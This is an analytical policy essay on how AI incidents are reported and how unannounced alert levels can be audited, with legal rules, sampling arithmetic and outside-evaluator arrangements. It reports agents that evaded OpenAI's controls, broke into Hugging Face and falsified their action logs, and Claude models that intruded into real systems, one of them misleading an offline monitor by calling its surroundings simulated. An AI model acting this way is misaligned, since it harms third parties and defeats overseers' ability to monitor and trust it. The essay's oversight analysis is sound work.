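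These duties end secrecy towards the state but do little to end it towards the public. The Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers to a confidential portal. CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit newsroom, explains that nobody can obtain the incident reports through a public-records request. Even the legislators and governor who receive the reports may see versions without the trade secrets. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual incident summary as due on 1 January 2027, and the Act requires Cal OES to anonymize it.

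A large developer that fails to report breaks the law, as Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) confirms, and risks a fine of up to $1 million. What happens after a company reports is less clear, and *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research institute LawAI, lists this among the Act's limitations. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. As in the SolarWinds ruling, a company is safer saying nothing than giving false reassurance.

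The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Providers can comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. The code's deadlines run from when a company learns that its model was involved: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

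These duties may not cover a model that stays inside the company. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, they apply once a provider places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model that drove most of the intrusion. OpenAI's own governance framework applies its processes for assessing and reducing severe risks to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

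New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the governor's office, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. After amendments this year, the act's definition of a reportable incident largely follows California's, so the main difference for developers is how quickly they must report.

### OpenAI's voluntary framework

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, went further than these laws, at least on paper. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc". It had often waited to collect several cases into one report or to add them to the documentation for a new model.

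Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case, which safety and alignment staff then place on one of three tracks. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (2026), OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, go on a slower track, for which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports no fixed timetable. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

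OpenAI released six cases with the framework. In one, a model looking for earnings figures searched public code for other people's access keys and, when it still couldn't get the figures, made them up. The oldest case dated from October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had also disclosed incidents months late.

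The slow track's weakness is that it has no deadline, even for the incidents that matter most to outsiders. OpenAI told Reuters that the Hugging Face incident would have gone on this track, as Varghese reported in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders, but nobody outside the company takes part. The framework covers how models behave, so OpenAI could also publish a full report of an incident without mentioning that it had raised an alert level.

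### Three dates in the summer of 2026

The table applies these rules to the alert of 27 June, the compromised service that OpenAI found on 5 July, and the evidence of 20 July that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The dates are deadlines, counted from the day of each event. New York's law and OpenAI's framework were not in force, so their rows show the deadlines that would have applied if they had been.

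| Rule | 27 June alert | 5 July compromise | 20 July finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably no report | Arguable; 20 July | Arguable, with a stronger case; 4 August |
| EU code of practice | Probably no report | Arguable; 10 July | Probably a report, for the commercial model; 25 July |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably no report | Arguable; 8 July | Arguable, with a stronger case; 23 July |
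| OpenAI's framework | Probably a report; 7 or 15 July on the faster tracks | Probably a report; the track is unclear | A report, with no fixed date |

Under SB 53, only the fourth kind of incident, which involves deception, could apply, because nobody died or suffered bodily injury and the losses were far below $1 billion. On 27 June agents were getting around OpenAI's controls by exchanging messages and moving through its network, but this didn't obviously involve deception. The unauthorised account that responders found on 5 July looks more deceptive. The case became stronger still after 20 July, because investigators found that agents had falsified some records of their actions.

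Lawyers could dispute two further conditions. The Act exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it. ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking, and probably not deception of OpenAI, so the exemption may not apply. The company would also have to accept that the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage. Because the reports are confidential, the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

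Under the EU code, the 20 July finding fits the category of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI couldn't rely entirely on the other model being unreleased, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, had also taken part. The 5 July compromise is harder to classify, since the damage was inside OpenAI and the commercial model's role is unclear. Either way, the European Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August.

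The deadlines matter as much as the definitions. The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Even if California had treated the 27 June alert as reportable, the report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside. A report on the 5 July compromise would have been due on 20 July, the day OpenAI worked out what had happened. The two faster tracks in OpenAI's own framework are "ready for disclosure" and "minor investigation". If 3 July counts as a public holiday, the first would have made the alert public four days before the intrusion began, while the second could have delayed disclosure until two days after it ended.

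None of the three laws would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face. The reports go to governments. On 8 or 10 July, a regulator would have had no more reason than OpenAI did to think of Hugging Face.

### A test on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined why rules like these miss incidents. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applied them step by step to ten documented incidents. At each step they asked whether the evidence available at the time would have triggered a response, then changed details of the case to see when the answer changed.

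The criteria first establish whether AI was a cause and whether the event is in scope. Cases involving any of a short list of dangers, including theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control, are escalated immediately, without waiting for confirmed harm. Other cases are assessed with questions about related incidents, severity, spread across borders and irreversible damage, and a final question catches near misses. Five of the ten incidents were rated "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard".

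In a companion post, Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, named three designs that cause rules to miss incidents:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** A developer may see someone steal a model's weights but never see what the thief does with them. By the time the harm is visible, it may be too late to intervene.
- **Judging each incident alone.** At its peak, xAI's Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images of people without their consent every hour. One image might rate as moderate, while the whole pattern was severe.
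- **Using legal thresholds that nobody can test quickly.** Responders can't easily decide during an emergency whether an event infringes EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The academic paper adds a fourth design, which treats lasting harms, such as psychological damage to a chatbot's users, as if they were single events with a beginning and an end.

The first problem is worse in California's law than the paper suggests. The paper quotes a definition that covers theft of weights if it causes death, injury or property damage. That wording, which FindLaw reproduces, comes from the chapter on whistleblowers. The definition that governs company reports leaves out property damage, so a theft that caused only financial loss would have to qualify some other way.

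The first two designs also explain the empty left side of the table above. On 27 June no outsider had suffered confirmed harm, and the alert looked minor to anyone who didn't know what another team had seen in May. European financial rules already require banks to add together related computer incidents with the same root cause, and an AI developer could apply that rule to its own alert levels without waiting for legislation.

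The study is useful for finding gaps but can't show that its criteria would work well. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results, and it acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently. Nearly all the cases were already known to be serious, so the results are weak evidence of how many harmless events the criteria would escalate. In one discarded case, OpenAI allegedly didn't alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria filtered this case out because AI had not caused the attack, which is awkward for anyone who cares about warnings.

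### Telling a few people in confidence

A developer could keep the level from the public while telling regulators and affected parties privately. The evidence on the five premises supports this option better than full secrecy or full publicity. It warns the outsiders who can protect themselves, gives attackers little information, and spares staff public embarrassment if the alarm proves false.

Security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw in private and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, even if the maker hasn't repaired it. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry. A confidential alert needs a deadline too, or the company can describe the investigation as unfinished for as long as it likes.

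Telling regulators and victims privately has drawbacks. Each additional person who knows could leak the information. A victim may have its own legal duty to inform customers or investors, so a developer can't demand silence in return for a warning. A confidential report can also weaken the pressure on a company if the regulator lacks the staff to read it, because the company can still say that it told the authorities. Developers would also still have an incentive to choose a lower level, though probably a weaker one, since a call from a regulator is less frightening than a headline.

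A workable rule would set different timing for affected organisations, regulators and the public. The developer would call an affected organisation as soon as it had reasonable grounds to think its own agents were involved, whatever the alert level. It would tell a regulator within a few days of declaring any level that stops work, and explain why it thinks a restart is safe. It would tell the public when it lowers the level, or sooner if people could protect themselves.

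OpenAI more or less met this standard on 20 and 21 July, but the rule would have made more difference earlier. OpenAI would have had to explain its 7 July restart to somebody outside the company within days, including why agents had taken over an internal service. Writing that explanation might have shown that nobody knew why. The benefit is uncertain, because a busy regulator could have accepted "we fixed the flaw" as readily as OpenAI's own leaders apparently did.

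Private warnings also depend on the people who answer questions from outside the company. The SEC alleged that when one of the two attacked customers asked SolarWinds whether it had seen similar activity before, an employee said no and then messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied." If Hugging Face had called OpenAI on 12 July to ask about strange traffic, the staff who deal with suppliers would probably have known nothing about the agents and could have given an equally wrong answer in good faith. A company that keeps its alert levels unannounced should make sure that whoever takes such a call can find out the current level and the reason for it within minutes.

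## How unannounced levels are audited

Outsiders can't compare an unannounced alert level with what happens next, as they can with an announced one, so somebody with access to the company's records has to check whether staff chose the level well.

### What the record should contain

An auditor wants to know whether a decision was reasonable given what staff knew when they made it. People who know how an incident ended are bad at remembering how it looked at the start, so staff have to write the record when they make the decision. The left column below lists what the record should contain. The right column gives what OpenAI has made public about its alert of 27 June 2026, when responders let a hacking test continue even though its agents had moved into the surrounding network.

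| The record should contain | What is public about 27 June |
|---|---|
| The time of the signal and of each later step | The date |
| The signal | A security tool flagged agents probing the research network |
| Who saw it | On-call responders |
| The level chosen | None; OpenAI apparently had no scale |
| Any dissent | Nothing |
| Actions taken | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
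| The reason for closing the alert or lowering the level | Nothing |

OpenAI may have all of this in its on-call notes. An auditor would most need the information missing from the two rows marked "nothing." A written reason would show whether the responders had ruled out a danger or had only found an explanation for the traffic. A note of dissent would show whether someone had noticed the problem but failed to convince the others, which calls for a different remedy than if nobody had noticed it.

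Few people will write down a disagreement with their manager unless there is an accepted way to do so. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an employee who disagrees with a document can file a "non-concurrence", which stays with the document as it goes up for approval.

The company also has to protect the record from its own agents. In July, some of OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of their action logs, so an alert log should be kept on a system that agents can't reach and that timestamps entries automatically.

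### Closed alerts

Companies closely review the alerts that led them to raise a level. Executives ask about them, and if the alarm was false, the people whose work it interrupted will complain. But an alert that one responder closes without raising the level may never be reviewed by anyone else. If the responder was wrong, the company may not find out until somebody is harmed.

An audit that covered only raised levels would find the unnecessary alarms but none of the missed ones, and staff who knew this would learn to raise fewer. Auditors should therefore spend most of their time on alerts that staff closed without escalating.

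There are usually too many to read. Suppose a developer closed 20,000 alerts last year, and an auditor draws 300 at random and finds that staff judged every one correctly. If the true share of misjudged alerts is p, the chance of drawing 300 good ones in a row is

(1 − p)^300.

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. At that rate, 200 of the 20,000 alerts would be misjudged, and a single misjudged alert was enough in June.

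The bound falls slowly as the sample grows. The auditor would have to read nearly 2,800 alerts, and find no mistakes, to lower it from 200 alerts to 20. To rule out even one mistake, again with 95% confidence, the auditor would have to read 19,000 of the 20,000.

Auditors can work more efficiently by looking where mistakes are likely. Suppose that staff misjudged 20 of 20,000 alerts. A random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including any of them. But if 1,000 of the alerts involved traffic to an outside address, and 15 of the 20 mistakes are among those, then a random sample of 300 from that group has a more than 99% chance of including at least one. A targeted sample provides no information about the other 19,000 alerts, so a sensible audit would also include a smaller random sample.

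All these figures assume that the auditor recognises a misjudged alert on reading it. An auditor who recognises only half of them has to double the bound, to about 400. The responders of 27 June understood most of the facts and still drew the wrong conclusion, and another security specialist reading their notes might have agreed with them.

### Anthropic's transcript searches

Sampling also assumes that the auditor is drawing from a complete list. Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how that can fail.

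Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own cyber evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its review of 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. Within a day, the company had found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In each, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic notified its evaluation partner and the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions.

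No alert preceded these events, so even a perfect audit of Anthropic's closed alerts would have missed them. The company acknowledged that real-time monitoring and a more thorough review of the transcripts or network logs could have revealed the problem sooner.

The review was also incomplete, because the AI agent Anthropic used to search the transcripts quickly missed a set from other runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling files for METR, which was to investigate the incidents. They included a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that had gone unnoticed since January. The model had been unable to abort its task before it broke into outside systems. An agent's attempt to stop its own work would make a good trigger, since it is rare, easy to detect and hard to explain away.

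No sample of the 141,006 runs could have uncovered the January incident, because it wasn't one of them. Financial auditors face the same problem when a company leaves debts out of its books. They can't find a missing debt in the ledger, so they start from the payments the company made after the end of the year and work back. An AI developer can similarly start from the network's record of outside connections and check that each one belongs to a run on the list.

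Anthropic's next search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents is a useful but weak check. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. The four were also similar, since all came from hacking exercises that the same partner had built, so finding them is little evidence of how well the search would find other kinds of incidents.

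A model that reviews other models can also be misled by what they write. Anthropic tested whether its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the most worrying one, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, and the monitor accepted this as true. The large search did find this incident, and Anthropic says that its separate live monitors catch such behaviour reliably. Still, it would be better for an auditor to judge an alert by what the agent did before reading the agent's explanation.

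Anthropic also changed its mind about what the incidents meant. In July it considered them closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. After weeks of further tests, it concluded that the models had dismissed strong evidence that the targets were real, and that its own claims about their beliefs had been too strong. Companies should be able to make such corrections, but the log has to keep the original judgement alongside the new one. Otherwise an auditor will see only the final judgement and conclude that staff had been right from the start.

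### Committees inside the company

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders who assess the company's models and safeguards, can see almost everything and has the expertise to understand it. But its members work for the executives they advise. Those executives make the decision under the Preparedness Framework, and the public learns of the group's advice only if OpenAI chooses to publish it.

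The Safety and Security Committee is part of the board, so it is further from the people whose decisions it reviews. It can ask management for reports, and the board can overrule management. But the committee will find it hard to know what to ask for, because nobody thought the closed alerts worth sending upwards, and directors who read only what management sends them will never see one. The committee could correct this with little effort by asking for a random sample of closed alerts each quarter, together with every note of dissent.

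### Evaluators from outside

Outside evaluators are more independent, and they have had much better access since the summer. How much they may publish still varies widely.

Besides their six-day inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, though with an escort and on devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public. The two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers of the summary can't tell whether it leaves out something important.

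Since October, six employees of the outside evaluator METR have had office space at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

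A METR project at Anthropic that began before the embedded work shows both the value and the limits of this right. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared the company's August public report with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This is a capability threshold, not an alert level, but audits are meant to bring out this kind of disagreement, in which an outsider examines the same evidence as the company and questions its classification.

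The public has little way to judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but wrote in a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a road map" for going faster. That is a fair reason to withhold research methods, but it would be a poor reason to withhold the times when staff opened and closed an alert, since those would not help a competitor train a model.

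OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months examining models during training, evaluations and internal use, and that Apollo may explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review the company's alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match the employee-level access that Anthropic had promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed in September.

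| Checker | What it can see | Independence | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Nearly everything about models and safeguards | Works for OpenAI's executives | Nothing without OpenAI |
| Safety and Security Committee | What it asks management for | Part of OpenAI's board | What the board agrees to |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI pilot | Code, documents and some staff, with an escort | OpenAI chose them | A broad summary |
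| METR, embedded at Anthropic | About as much as internal risk staff, with some exclusions | Anthropic chose it; donors fund it | Its findings, with redactions it can dispute |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Anthropic chose it | What Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Training, tests and internal use, within limits | OpenAI chose it | Reports, and an account of its limits |
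| Members of Congress | What the company sends them | Elected | Nearly anything they receive |

The companies chose every outside evaluator in the table and can decline to renew arrangements they dislike. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, even if it takes no money. METR accepts no payment for its work, although developers give it free use of their models. Its funding is also secure for now, since it reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

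Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. This standard is harder to apply to Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, is one of Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic, which accounts for a tiny part of its business, but since late 2025 the two companies have partnered to sell Claude to other businesses. A critical report on Claude would be awkward for Accenture's sales staff. Anthropic says its evaluator partnerships other than METR's are at an early stage, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

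Companies also have a reason to limit outside access, since every outsider who has it could leak information. METR had two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator that held a developer's full alert log, including every weakness the developer's responders had found, would be a more attractive target.

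No published arrangement specifically mentions closed alerts. METR probably has broad enough access at Anthropic to include them, and it could draw a random sample of them without a new agreement.

### Legislators and the law

Members of Congress are independent of the companies and free to publish, but an individual member can't compel a company to answer. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to Dario Amodei in August with questions about Anthropic's incidents and received a reply on 24 August. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and listed questions he considered unanswered. Several were about facts that an audit record would contain. He asked whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, whether anyone kept network logs and who was responsible for reading them, and what rules required staff to report an incident to the company's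 leaders.

Casar also asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. It couldn't, and it later disclosed the fourth. In the same post, it announced an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. The agreement addressed some of Casar's concerns, but not his request for the logs. Anthropic had already said that it couldn't release more transcripts at that stage without putting the affected organisations at risk.

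One advantage of a letter over an evaluator's report is that anyone can see what Anthropic was asked and check later whether it replied, even when the answers aren't public.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. Their usefulness will depend on what the auditors examine. If auditors only confirm that a developer has a written procedure, OpenAI could pass with its incident response plan, which it had already summarised publicly before the July intrusion. Auditors have to read individual decisions to learn whether staff follow the procedure. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits, the law won't solve the problem of auditor independence.

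### Investigations run through lawyers

Anthropic withholds legally privileged information from METR, along with customer data and the design of its models. Companies often have their lawyers direct the investigation of a serious incident, which can make the investigation's records privileged.

In American law, privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court said in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A responder's entry in the ordinary alert log doesn't become privileged just because someone later sends a copy to a lawyer. But an analysis of why the responder closed the alert might be privileged if a lawyer commissioned it.

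Courts have disagreed about when a company can withhold the results of an investigation arranged through its lawyers. In 2015 a court let the retailer Target withhold most documents from its lawyers' inquiry into a data breach, partly because Target had also carried out a separate, ordinary investigation whose results the other side could obtain. In 2020 another court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on the bank's data breach. A law firm had commissioned the report, but the bank already had a contract with the security firm and would have wanted much the same work anyway.

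The greater danger to an audit is probably that no one writes the document in the first place. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 people involved in responding to breaches. It reports that lawyers often told investigators not to make recommendations in writing, limited who could read the findings, and sometimes discouraged a written report altogether, to keep damaging documents away from people who might sue. Without a written report, even an auditor with full access would have nothing to read, and the company's own engineers would learn less from the incident.

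An investigation run through lawyers can keep part of the record from auditors, though usually not the log itself. Lawyers have good reason to withhold documents, because a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to an evaluator may lose the protection against everyone else, including a victim of its agents. A developer can reduce the conflict by running two investigations, as Target did. Responders would write the alert record and a plain account of causes as part of their ordinary work, and lawyers would keep their advice separate. The log should also note when lawyers took over an inquiry and how many documents they withheld, so that an auditor can at least report how much is missing.

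### Staff as a check

Employees see alerts that auditors do not sample. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

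The quarterly rule is valuable because it takes a concern past the managers who might have dismissed it. But the Act's threshold for a "catastrophic" risk is so high that an engineer who thinks a colleague closed an alert too quickly could rarely claim the risk meets it. The list of people an employee may safely report to also omits outside evaluators.

That omission matters more since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October. Both sides agree that the researchers were dismissed but disagree about why. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), that an investigation found they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It added that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public, but did not say what it was.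 It denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it has never dismissed anyone for that.

The researchers deny leaking confidential information. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that talking to METR was his job. He also wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

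The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI was looking for the source of a news story about Astra's design. According to Balesni, its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood scientist who had worked on METR's inquiry, of the leak, and asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the three had set messages to disappear. OpenAI says it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to the press. Wang's case seems to have been different. She says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's e-mail, using access that she had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier. A spokeswoman said the access itself was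 not the problem.

The public evidence isn't enough to decide between these accounts. Disappearing messages destroy part of the record, which is a problem for investigators and auditors. But an employee who doesn't know which conversation led to a colleague losing his job will avoid all of them. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. If that is right, evaluators will have the same access to OpenAI's documents as before but learn less from its staff.

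SB 53 might cover some of what happened. Balesni had talked to a senior executive and a board member about his worries over models whose reasoning humans can't read. Those conversations could count as protected reports if they concerned a danger the Act recognises. Korbak would have more difficulty claiming that protection, because the conversations in dispute were with METR.

The three researchers also wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, asking OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors and warning that it might use their dismissal as an excuse not to. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts, and it signed the four agreements about five weeks later, but the assessors have narrower access than the researchers probably wanted.

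David Robinson's resignation, also in the autumn, was a different kind of protest. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches. In his essay for *The Atlantic*, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, he wrote that in three and a half years he had, as far as he knew, never met a colleague with experience in keeping aircraft safe or preventing nuclear meltdowns. He wants AI companies to hire such people and to build enough layers of protection that an ordinary human mistake can't cause a disaster. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct".

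OpenAI replied, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, that it is expanding its work with outside evaluators and its real-time monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It has done all of these things since July, but that doesn't answer Robinson's complaint that it does them after something has gone wrong. A log of closed alerts would be better evidence for or against that complaint, because it would show how often staff acted on a small warning before there was any harm.

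Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors. At a minimum, the rules would name the people staff may contact at each evaluator, the subjects staff may discuss without asking first, and a messaging system that keeps a copy of each message. If a developer then dismissed someone for breaking the rules, it could point to the specific rule they broke.
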